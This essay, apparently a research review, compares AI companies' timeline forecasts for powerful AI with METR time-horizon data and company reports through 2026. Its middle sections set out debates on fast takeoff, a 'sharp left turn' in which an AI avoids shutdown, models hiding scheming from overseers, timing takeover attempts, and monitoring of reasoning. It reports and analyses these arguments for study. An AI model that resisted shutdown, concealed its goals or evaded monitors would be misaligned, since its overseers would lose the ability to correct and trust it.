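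The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concedes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to move the panel's AGI date earlier, but how much earlier is unclear. The largest underestimates were in mathematics and coding, where answers are easy to check and Ord's argument also implies fast progress. The forecast of little effect on the wider economy has been accurate so far.

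Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggested that what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If the "1–2 years" that Amodei gave for powerful AI in January 2026 also took one to three times as long, it would arrive between early 2027 and early 2032. Nobody knows whether errors grow in proportion over longer periods, but a company with the best short-term record could still be wrong by several years about when powerful AI will arrive.

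### Reasons to say early, reasons to say late

AI companies have reasons to give early dates. Investors will pay more for a share in something that could transform the economy in two years than in twenty, and governments listen more closely to a company that says time is short. Even sincere employees are probably a biased sample, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it. Anthropic has acknowledged the risk of bias.

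Outsiders have their own reasons to name later dates. A professor who predicts AGI by 2028 risks embarrassment if it hasn't come by 2029, but may retire before a prediction of 2050 can be checked. Ord worries that a named year will pass without incident and discredit everyone who mentioned it, and this risk encourages people to name later years. Some sceptics also have a professional or financial stake. LeCun has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models, and Marcus has spent years arguing that they are inadequate.

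Forecasters' motives can justify discounting their forecasts, but they don't show which date is right. People's views also don't always match what their employer would suggest. Erdil now works at Google DeepMind, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity in March 2026 that timelines of one to four years were consistent with existing trends.

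## The case that progress will not be gradual enough to learn from

Even a company that correctly predicts when powerful AI will arrive could be wrong to think it can learn to handle such AI by building weaker versions first. OpenAI's iterative deployment and Google DeepMind's safety plan both depend on learning this way. The best-known case against it comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who cofounded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that AI could speed up its own improvement, that an AI's skills may keep working in situations where its safety training fails, and that nobody can use weaker systems to practise for the first one able to take over the world. The last argument is the hardest to answer because it holds even if every measure of capability rises smoothly.

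### Improvements that lead to more improvements

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to make itself more intelligent. People have built on their discoveries for thousands of years, but they could not enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could add hardware and rewrite its own software, so he thought it could improve much faster than humanity has.

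Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in a pile of uranium can split an atom and release more neutrons. Yudkowsky uses *k* for the average number of new neutrons that each one leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. Fermi pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod in steps, and after each step the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Before the last step, he predicted that it would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until his team shut the pile down. Anyone who had only watched the earlier steps would have expected it to level off again.

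The pile's *k* was 1.0006, and the reaction grew slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge after a delay. The prompt neutrons alone gave a *k* of 0.9946. If they had reached 1.0006 by themselves, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did.

Similar arithmetic can apply to an AI that improves itself. Suppose each unit of improvement lets it find *k* more units. If *k* is below 1, one initial unit yields 1/(1 − *k*) units in total, which is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. If *k* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Researchers would struggle to tell 0.99 from 1.01 by comparing one round with the next.

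Yudkowsky said that he was not arguing from the analogy, and he treated the size of the returns as an open question. If each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing, self-improvement fizzles out. If AI joins an economy that already reinvests its gains, growth speeds up gradually. As evidence for an explosion, he argued that the evolutionary step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not become exponentially harder to reach. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", and we cannot infer the returns on machine-learning research from natural selection.

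### Skills that carry over when safety training does not

Soares expects a break in progress that does not require AI to redesign itself. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he argued that at some point an AI will start to work well in domains far beyond its training, and that the training meant to keep it safe will stop working. He called this a sharp left turn. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes by giving them hunger and a liking for sex. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented contraception instead of starting to eat and mate for the sake of their genes.

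In his view, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because the same logic underlies them all. No similar process leads an AI to the goals its developers prefer, since good reasoning is useful for almost any goal. He imagined a company that trains its AI to follow instructions in simulated worlds, to let operators remove it from a game and to answer moral questions correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI becomes far more capable. Its lessons about reasoning still apply, but being shut down would now stop it from achieving its goals, so it looks for ways to avoid shutdown.

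The evolutionary analogy is a single case, and Soares concedes that people can foresee the problem and adjust their training, which natural selection could not do. The prediction is also hard to test. He said he would not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him, because he expects models to do well on them before the turn. He might change his mind if the scientific understanding of intelligence improved, or if AI passed certain capability thresholds without a turn, though he could not say exactly which. He admitted that people who doubt him now will probably go on doubting until it is too late.

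A sharp left turn involves a leap in capability, so it conflicts with Google DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity. In the discussion of *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, an essay reviewing the dispute, one contributor argued that developers can learn from each generation of models and add whatever its training lacked. A reply recast this as the claim that no sharp left turn will ever happen because none has happened yet. That is a little unfair, because the contributor only called smooth scaling a reason for optimism. The essay also sets out the opposite case, that alignment generalises *further* than capabilities. It traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much AI will do on its own rather than under supervision.

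### A worse version first

Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that such a break was unlikely because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Before anyone has an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will have a very powerful one that is already transforming the economy. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier for an AI that was nearly as good, and made enormous profits from it. By the time the most dangerous systems exist, people should already have experience with powerful ones.

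The difference between chimpanzees and humans looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, since a modest change in the brain had enormous consequences. Christiano replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will be trying to make early AI useful, so he expected its usefulness to rise much more steadily.

He also gave slow takeoff a testable definition. Takeoff is slow if the world's economic output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Whether this happens depends on how fast AI's contribution grows as well as how smoothly. A calculation in *A slow takeoff might still look fast* puts the dividing line at roughly a threefold increase each year, assuming AI can fully substitute for people. In the table below, people produce one unit of output a year, and AI's output matches theirs in year 4.

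| Year | Total output if AI's share triples yearly | Total output if AI's share grows tenfold yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 11.00 |

If AI's output triples each year, the economy takes about four years to double and then doubles again in the fifth. If AI's output grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling begins just after year 3, when the economy has grown by only about an eighth. AI's output grows at a constant rate in both cases, but by Christiano's definition the first takeoff is slow and the second is fast. Christiano himself still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

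Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky accepted that powerful technologies have precursors but denied that the precursors must have a proportionate effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, yet they have far less than 10% of humanity's impact. He also argued that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. A precursor might also appear only a month, or even an hour, before the more powerful technology. He expected regulation to keep early AI from transforming the economy, since designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval takes months.

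Christiano predicted that AI's usefulness in each field would rise steadily until it was comparable to people's, and that doubling its impact would then take something like a year, not weeks. Once AI had doubled the overall speed of AI research, he thought the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If that pattern continued, all the remaining doublings would fit into about a year, which would leave a safety team very little time.

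Coding has developed much as Christiano predicted in the chat. He expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would speed up programming a great deal before anything drastic happened. After several years of weaker assistants, AI now writes most of the code for some programmers. Yudkowsky expected more jumps in coding ability, but he did not deny that useful precursors would appear. This history supports Christiano's view that weaker versions are useful, but it does not show whether they prepare anyone for the last steps.

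### The first attempt that counts

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between the time before an AI is able to take over the world and the time after. Before that point, developers can see an AI fail, work out what went wrong and try again. Afterwards, one serious failure could leave nobody to learn from it. So the method developers use to align the first AI able to take over has to work on the first attempt.

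Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that earlier tests teach developers something. Rocket engineers learn a great deal on the ground but can adjust very little after launch. However, tests of a weaker AI leave out the most important condition, a real opportunity to take control. An AI with no chance of success has little reason to try, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do with a good chance. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a critical reply to their book, fairly describes the problem: developers will train AI on tasks that are easy to grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster, and the AI will then become much more intelligent and have far more freedom to act.

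This objection applies even if capabilities improve smoothly. Boaz Barak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, criticised the book in *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), and a participant in the discussion that followed gave an example with no jump in ability. Suppose an AI's chance of taking over successfully rises by one percentage point a day, and the AI knows the chance and will try once the chance reaches 23%. It behaves perfectly for 22 days and makes its attempt on day 23.

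The developers could set a trap by making the AI believe that its chances of success are five percentage points higher than they are. The AI would then act on day 18, and the developers might be able to study a failed attempt, but they would have to accept an 18% chance that it succeeded. If the AI waited until it was 99% sure, the same trap would trigger an attempt with a 94% chance of success. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure reliably what an AI believes about its chances. But the example shows how a decision can change suddenly when the ability behind it changes gradually.

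The stakes can also cross a threshold while an AI's reliability stays the same. Suppose a model fails badly in one task out of a million and performs a million tasks a day. While the worst it can do is delete a customer's files, the company has about one failure a day to learn from. Once the worst is an irreversible takeover, the same error rate is intolerable. Benchmark scores would not show when this happened.

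The argument shows that safety methods must generalise to an untested situation, not that they will fail to. A review in Lawfare called the book's central thesis unproven because it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Gradual progress matters most to the last question. In the comments on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, one critic argued that three years of working with near-human AI would make it far more complicated to judge whether a takeover was likely. Researchers could do a lot in that time, including getting AI to help them, though they would still face a first attempt at the end.

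### Whether earlier failures resemble later ones

Barak expects a long series of models, each somewhat more capable and more widely used than the last. In his view, developers therefore have to generalise only from each model to the next, rather than from a chatbot that gives out a drug recipe to an AI that takes over the world. He also expects different skills to become superhuman at different times, and people to have AI to help with their defences. Yudkowsky replied that, however small the steps, developers must still cross from conditions where failure is survivable to conditions where "failure kills the observer".

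Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah agrees that safety methods will have to carry over to the point at which AI becomes able to take over, but he told Wiblin that he expects many of the problems to appear earlier. The hardest ones include supervising AI that knows more than its supervisors and understanding what happens inside a model, and researchers can work on both now. He also doesn't expect training to produce the kind of misalignment Yudkowsky fears. Developers currently use reinforcement learning on tasks lasting a week at most, which should teach a model to grab rewards within that period, not to pursue a goal over years.

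For the same reason, Shah is not very alarmed by the cases in which models have lied or schemed. Having looked at the details, he thinks most of them do not resemble a competent AI pursuing an ambitious goal of its own. If he is right, that is reassuring about the models, but it weakens the case for learning from their failures, because correcting these failures would be poor practice for correcting the dangerous kind.

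Evidence from current models does not yet distinguish between the two views. Barak would expect alignment methods to work reasonably well on these models, and Soares also predicted good results before the turn. When Barak asked what would change the other side's view, one participant wanted models that almost never fail at alignment tasks within their abilities. For example, they should almost never lie in their written reasoning or delete a whole codebase. Companies could meet that standard with today's models if their methods are as good as they hope. Failing to meet it would count against their optimism, but it would not show that progress will be abrupt.

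### Whether a model can hide its intentions

Barak finds it hard to believe that AI could hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. Thousands of copies of models from several companies will be running, and some should act too early and get caught. If models are becoming more inclined to scheme, meaning to pursue their own goals in secret, he expects people to notice well before any model can take over. He and his colleagues have already observed some tendency to scheme in experiments.

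Yudkowsky answered this in his 2021 chat with Christiano by arguing that an AI that expects to conceal only 95% of what it is doing will do nothing suspicious, and will act only when it is very sure of complete concealment. In the discussion with Barak, another participant made the problem more precise. Suppose models above ability level X can reliably hide their scheming, and takeover becomes possible at a much higher level, Y. Researchers can then study only schemers below X, and must hope that what they learn applies up to Y. The schemers they catch will also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that hide badly. If a new training method makes the signs of scheming disappear, researchers may not know whether it removed the scheming or taught the model to conceal it better.

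Barak's argument about many copies is strongest if the copies have different goals. A model pursuing something for itself may take a risk before a rival overtakes it, whereas copies that share a goal with each other and with their successors can wait without giving it up.

Observed scheming in weak models fits both accounts, and a lack of observed scheming in stronger ones would be ambiguous. One reason Shah gives to expect some warning is that developers can still read much of a model's reasoning. In December 2025, his median estimate was that this check would last another four or five years, though Pachocki has since reported that it is weakening at OpenAI. A check that works partially for years could still catch a good deal, but it would have to last until models approach the ability to take over. It might not, since Shah expects AI to take about a decade to match human researchers.

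In the same discussion, Kokotajlo agreed with Barak that progress would be fairly continuous, but thought it would be so fast that no AI would scheme against its company, take over its data centre and get caught before another succeeded. If he expected several such failures, he wrote, he would think people had several chances to learn to control AI of that power. An incident like that would be much stronger evidence for Barak's view than any number of small failures.

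### Whether anyone acts on the warnings

Barak does not assume that people will respond well. If AI ends in catastrophe, he expects humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all". Yudkowsky and Soares have a similar fear. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), written for their book's website, they explain why they expect even clear warnings to do little good.

They compare AI companies with NASA, which lost three astronauts when the Apollo 1 cabin caught fire in 1967. Its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line, and fifteen of the next sixteen missions succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers cannot trace the cause in the same way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, which may leave the underlying fault in place. OpenAI's case for learning from deployment is much stronger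 when the company can explain a failure than when it can only make the failure less frequent.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect each escape attempt to seem familiar because it is only a little more competent than the last. They doubt that a disaster caused by a weak AI would turn people against superintelligence, since companies could answer that a smarter AI would have avoided the mistake. Their main precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic, which did not lead governments to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, even though a laboratory accident remained a possible cause.

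Anyone can see what companies do after an incident, so their responses can be evidence for one side or the other. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that humanity had met the warnings so far with "a collective shrug". That is no longer quite true, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in 2026 after incidents involving their own models. But a pause was only the first step in NASA's response. Barak's view gains support if a company resumes because it has found and removed the cause, whereas resuming because the behaviour has become rare would be what Yudkowsky and Soares predicted.

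## How the labs' dates have fared against measured progress through 2026

By December 2026, OpenAI's September target for an automated research intern had passed, and the period in which Anthropic expected powerful AI, late 2026 to early 2027, had begun. OpenAI's deadline for solving superintelligence alignment was seven months away. Most of the evidence about these claims comes from the companies that made them. The main outside source is METR, which runs its own tests on models.

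### What a time horizon is

METR gives a model more than a hundred software tasks and hires skilled people to attempt most of the same ones. It uses the time people take as its measure of a task's difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the next step is to fit a logistic curve, which turns the length of a task into the model's chance of completing it. In effect METR assumes that

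log-odds of success = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

where *t* is the time people need for the task and *b* is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero, which means a 50% chance of success.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a horizon of 320 minutes. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported only that its horizon was at least 16 hours.

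These figures describe how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. When an AI agent completes one of METR's tasks, it usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR hires have about five years of relevant experience on average, but like new employees, they don't know the project. An engineer at an AI company would often need less time. So a 16-hour horizon does not mean a model can do two days of an OpenAI researcher's normal work.

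### Several doubling times from one series

In January 2026 METR (2026) re-estimated its horizons on a larger set of tasks. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts:

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Where 320 minutes would be after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 37 hours |
| Later readings in 2026 | About four months | 8-fold | 43 hours |
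| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 92 hours |

Four months has become the usual estimate of the doubling time. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave four months as Kokotajlo's estimate and four and a half as Lifland's. Both had previously used five and a half. After one year, a four-month doubling time gives a model that can do about a week of work, while an 89-day doubling time gives one that can do more than two weeks.

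In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, which in the worst case would bring Opus 4.5 down to 256 minutes. It affects the doubling times much less, because a 20% fall is only about a third of one doubling, and on the fastest trend the horizon had doubled about eight times since the start of 2024.

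Estimates of individual models' horizons are very imprecise. In a January note, METR (2026) pointed out that its first estimate for Opus 4.5, 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval running from under two hours to over twenty. According to the note, it was unclear whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to more than three and a half hours.

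METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and its January set had few that were hard enough for the best models. If a model completes nearly every task, the estimate is determined by the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. People had also completed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, so METR relied on estimates of how long the rest would take. The result for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower bound, which is not enough to tell whether progress sped up in 2026.

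Two outside reanalyses suggest that the trend is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong contributor ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human task times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically off by as much as people differ from one another. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

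Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in step with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he found that difficulty hardly changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. The earlier part of METR's chart therefore overstates how much models improved. The rise from 60 minutes to 16 hours is not affected, because all of it is above 30 minutes.

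METR has since tried to extend its range. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on tests of abilities that matter for AI research. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

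### The same models on real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have answers a computer can check, but real research is less tidy. In 2026 OpenAI and Google began to publish how often their agents succeed at real research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculates that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, even after raising OpenAI's number to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that convert general capability scores into METR horizons are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one.

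Part of this gap comes from how people define a task's length. Naam notes that an expert might finish one of METR's tasks up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. If the full factor of ten applied, a three- to fourfold gap would remain. That is about seven or eight months of progress when horizons double every four months, which would delay a forecast but not overturn it. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. This is only four months of data from one company, but if he is right, no fixed delay can correct a forecast that extrapolates METR's chart.

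The figures look better at lower success rates. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. Such an agent can be very useful if people can spot its failures quickly. For work that is hard to check, METR thinks an AI may need to succeed at least 98% of the time before automation is worthwhile.

### Powerful AI, property by property

Anthropic forecast an AI system with four properties for late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei's original definition includes two more. The verdicts below are for December 2026.

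| Property | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds Nobel winners in most fields | Partly met |
| Uses every interface open to a person at a computer | Partly met |
| Works alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks | Met for hours, though unreliably; partly for days; not for weeks |
| Operates laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | Cannot be judged from these measurements |
| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed (Amodei only) | Not met on speed; number unknown |
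| Copies work separately or cooperate (Amodei only) | Met in a basic form |

**Intellectual ability.** One of Amodei's examples was proving unsolved theorems, and AI did that in 2026. The evidence from other fields is mixed. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes P-Zero Research's TasteVal, a test of judgment in AI research. Models and 24 experts from leading companies worked on eight tasks from real AI development, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 beat the human baseline at about a thirtieth of the cost per attempt.

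TasteVal covers designing experiments and interpreting the results, but not choosing the problem, which is a large part of what Nobel committees reward. METR came closer to testing problem choice when it asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers to use. Its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI now exceeds the best people in parts of mathematics, but nobody has shown that it matches them in *most* fields.

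**Using a computer.** OpenAI's agents work all day with code, experiments and the company's internal systems. In its November update, OpenAI reported that they succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. The failures may not have come from trouble operating an interface, so they are weak evidence against Anthropic's version of the property, which requires only that the system can use every interface. Amodei's version requires more skill than the most capable humans have, and agents that fail at about two-thirds of launch tasks do not meet that standard.

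A 16-hour horizon means that a model has even odds of completing a task that would take a person about two working days. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* recounts that Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours and build a whole messaging app, but that is how long the model ran, so it is not comparable with METR's figure. Todd has estimated that the best available models can now handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours, though he extrapolated this from Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores rather than measuring it directly. Even the top of his range is one working week, whereas Amodei wrote of tasks that last weeks.

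METR's main tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and OpenAI's figures cover only AI research, so neither could be used to show that a model can run a laboratory's equipment and robots. Confirming Anthropic's forecast would require separate evidence of that ability.

**Copies and speed.** METR's figure of "several times" faster than people is below Amodei's range. The number of copies is harder to assess because the companies do not publish how many instances of their best models they could run at once. Actual use in research is still modest. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that agents did 5.7 eight-hour workdays for each OpenAI researcher per calendar day in October. That is about two agents running around the clock for each researcher, and 11 times the figure for May.

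**Cooperation.** Two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once during peak periods, and some of those agents start and direct others. This meets the literal wording, but how well large groups of agents cooperate on a hard scientific problem is a separate question.

A company could have a better system than any it has released. METR investigated this at Anthropic by examining internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR learned of three unreleased models, which had finished training between July and October. Even with these models, human researchers remained in control of the work and mostly used AI as an assistant. So Anthropic did not secretly have powerful AI by October.

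Anthropic's window leaves only a few months for a system to meet the remaining properties. The forecast in its web post has not yet failed but now looks likely to. If it does, the more cautious wording of the White House submission would still hold.

### Code written by AI

Amodei made a forecast in March 2025 that is much easier to check. He said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. Those periods ended in September 2025 and March 2026.

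The industry as a whole missed the September date by a wide margin. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2025 that AI was generating nearly half of the company's code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

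That is an enormous change in little more than a year, but the prediction of "essentially all" had not come true two months after the deadline, even at Amodei's own company. Axios's figure of 90% for Anthropic's products differs from the company's 80%, perhaps because they count different code. The companies reported all of these numbers themselves, and each chose what to include.

Amodei was therefore right about the direction and too early about the date, much as Todd found for company leaders in general.

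### The research intern

When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its intern goal, it was relying on its own measurements.

The evidence came from real requests by OpenAI's researchers to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, though people still had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

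In November OpenAI published how often agents succeeded without help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These are large gains in seven months, but Infobae reports that OpenAI warned some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. If researchers learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those, the success rate rises even when the model stays the same.

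OpenAI's claim is true by its own definition, since an intern that works "under human direction" may need interventions, and one that "can" do a task lasting a few days may still usually fail at it. But the goal would not be met if it meant that a researcher could hand over a job lasting several days and expect to get it back finished. The longest tasks in OpenAI's headline figures take at most one working day, and a month after the announcement agents completed about a third of them unaided. Nobody outside the company has tested the claim.

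In some ways the agents are more useful than an intern. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model. In another survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, and people who use a tool every day may overestimate what they would lose without it. The count of agent hours can also mislead. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* observes that OpenAI's August ratio of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday measures how much work the company delegates, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

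The automated researcher due in March 2028 will have to contribute ideas as well as labour. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI's researchers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his main idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training stages and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. The first signs of the next milestone have therefore appeared about 16 months before its date, but only in pretraining and only according to OpenAI's own staff.

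### The July 2027 alignment deadline

OpenAI's four-year deadline for solving the core problems of superintelligence alignment is not until July 2027. But the company is far behind Leike's schedule, which called for a nearly finished automated alignment researcher by mid-2026. In September 2026 OpenAI had only an intern-level automated researcher, and it did not mention the 2027 deadline in its account of its progress. It wrote that it could not assume alignment and safety would keep pace with capabilities.

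Models have arrived somewhat later than Leike had hoped, but they already do a large share of OpenAI's research coding, so the delay does not look like the harmless kind he had allowed for, in which models are too weak to help. Even if the company's researchers solved the problem in the next seven months, they would still have to convince outside experts that they had.

### AI 2027 as a yardstick

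The best-known forecast from outside the companies is *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In its scenario, AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Its many numerical predictions make it easier to check than anything Anthropic has published.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the scenario's pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of falling within 2027. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo added that newer data suggested a pace more like 75%. The same arithmetic then gives a takeoff from about August 2027 to late 2028.

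The people who wrote the scenario also graded it, and they had to decide how to combine very different predictions. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75%, but they thought this was a worse indicator and led with the lower figure. They also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push the dates later unless AI made up the difference.

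Their forecasts moved considerably during the year. In the April update, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software. He changed the date partly because Claude Opus 4.6's performance led him to lower his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They also added other forecasting methods because they were not sure that any particular time horizon corresponds to full automation.

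The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. The term means a system so capable that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

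The main cause was METR's study of Anthropic, which suggested that AI was already speeding up the company's progress far more than was likely under the group's model. The forecasters put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, and *AI 2027* had not reached that level until five months later. The scenario therefore had benchmark scores rising too fast and AI's contribution to building its successors growing too slowly.

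This revision depends on company data, which matters when using it to judge the companies' dates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR is independent, but readers have to trust its judgment about figures that only it and Anthropic have seen. Lifland and colleagues also wrote their post quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors. Their different methods gave medians from February 2027 to mid-2028, a wide spread for an event that may be only months away.

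Other forecasters moved less. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the shift but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He complained that people were revising their views based on information Anthropic and OpenAI had been giving them for months. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, now thinks full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, reversing his earlier view.

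Even these forecasts are later than Anthropic's. The AI Futures milestone nearest to powerful AI is a system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. The group's members gave it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, nine months after Anthropic's window closes. Those odds agree much better with Amodei's January 2026 essay, in which he saw a decent chance of powerful AI within one to two years.

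### What can be said about 2030

Google DeepMind's premise is that Exceptional AGI is *plausible* by 2030, which nothing that happened in 2026 could have refuted. The past year's evidence supports the premise, since METR's time horizons kept growing until they exceeded what its tests could measure, and the AI Futures forecasts moved earlier. But Exceptional AGI covers a wide range of non-physical work and most of the measurements concern software, so they cannot show whether the chance of reaching it by 2030 is 20% or 70%.

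Even Naam's figures, which are about the least favourable available, don't rule out 2030. If a model counted as a capable independent researcher once it completed 80% of real tasks that take a 40-hour week, Naam's 16 minutes at OpenAI would have to increase 150-fold, or a little over seven doublings. AI would reach that threshold in early 2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, in the second half of 2030 if it doubled every 196 days, which is METR's long-run rate, and at about the end of 2033 if real-world horizons doubled only once a year.

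Naam believes that the real-world rate is well below the benchmark rate, but nobody knows yet by how much. OpenAI has published only two rounds of these figures, using a different method each time, and Google has published one.

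## Whether capabilities have grown smoothly

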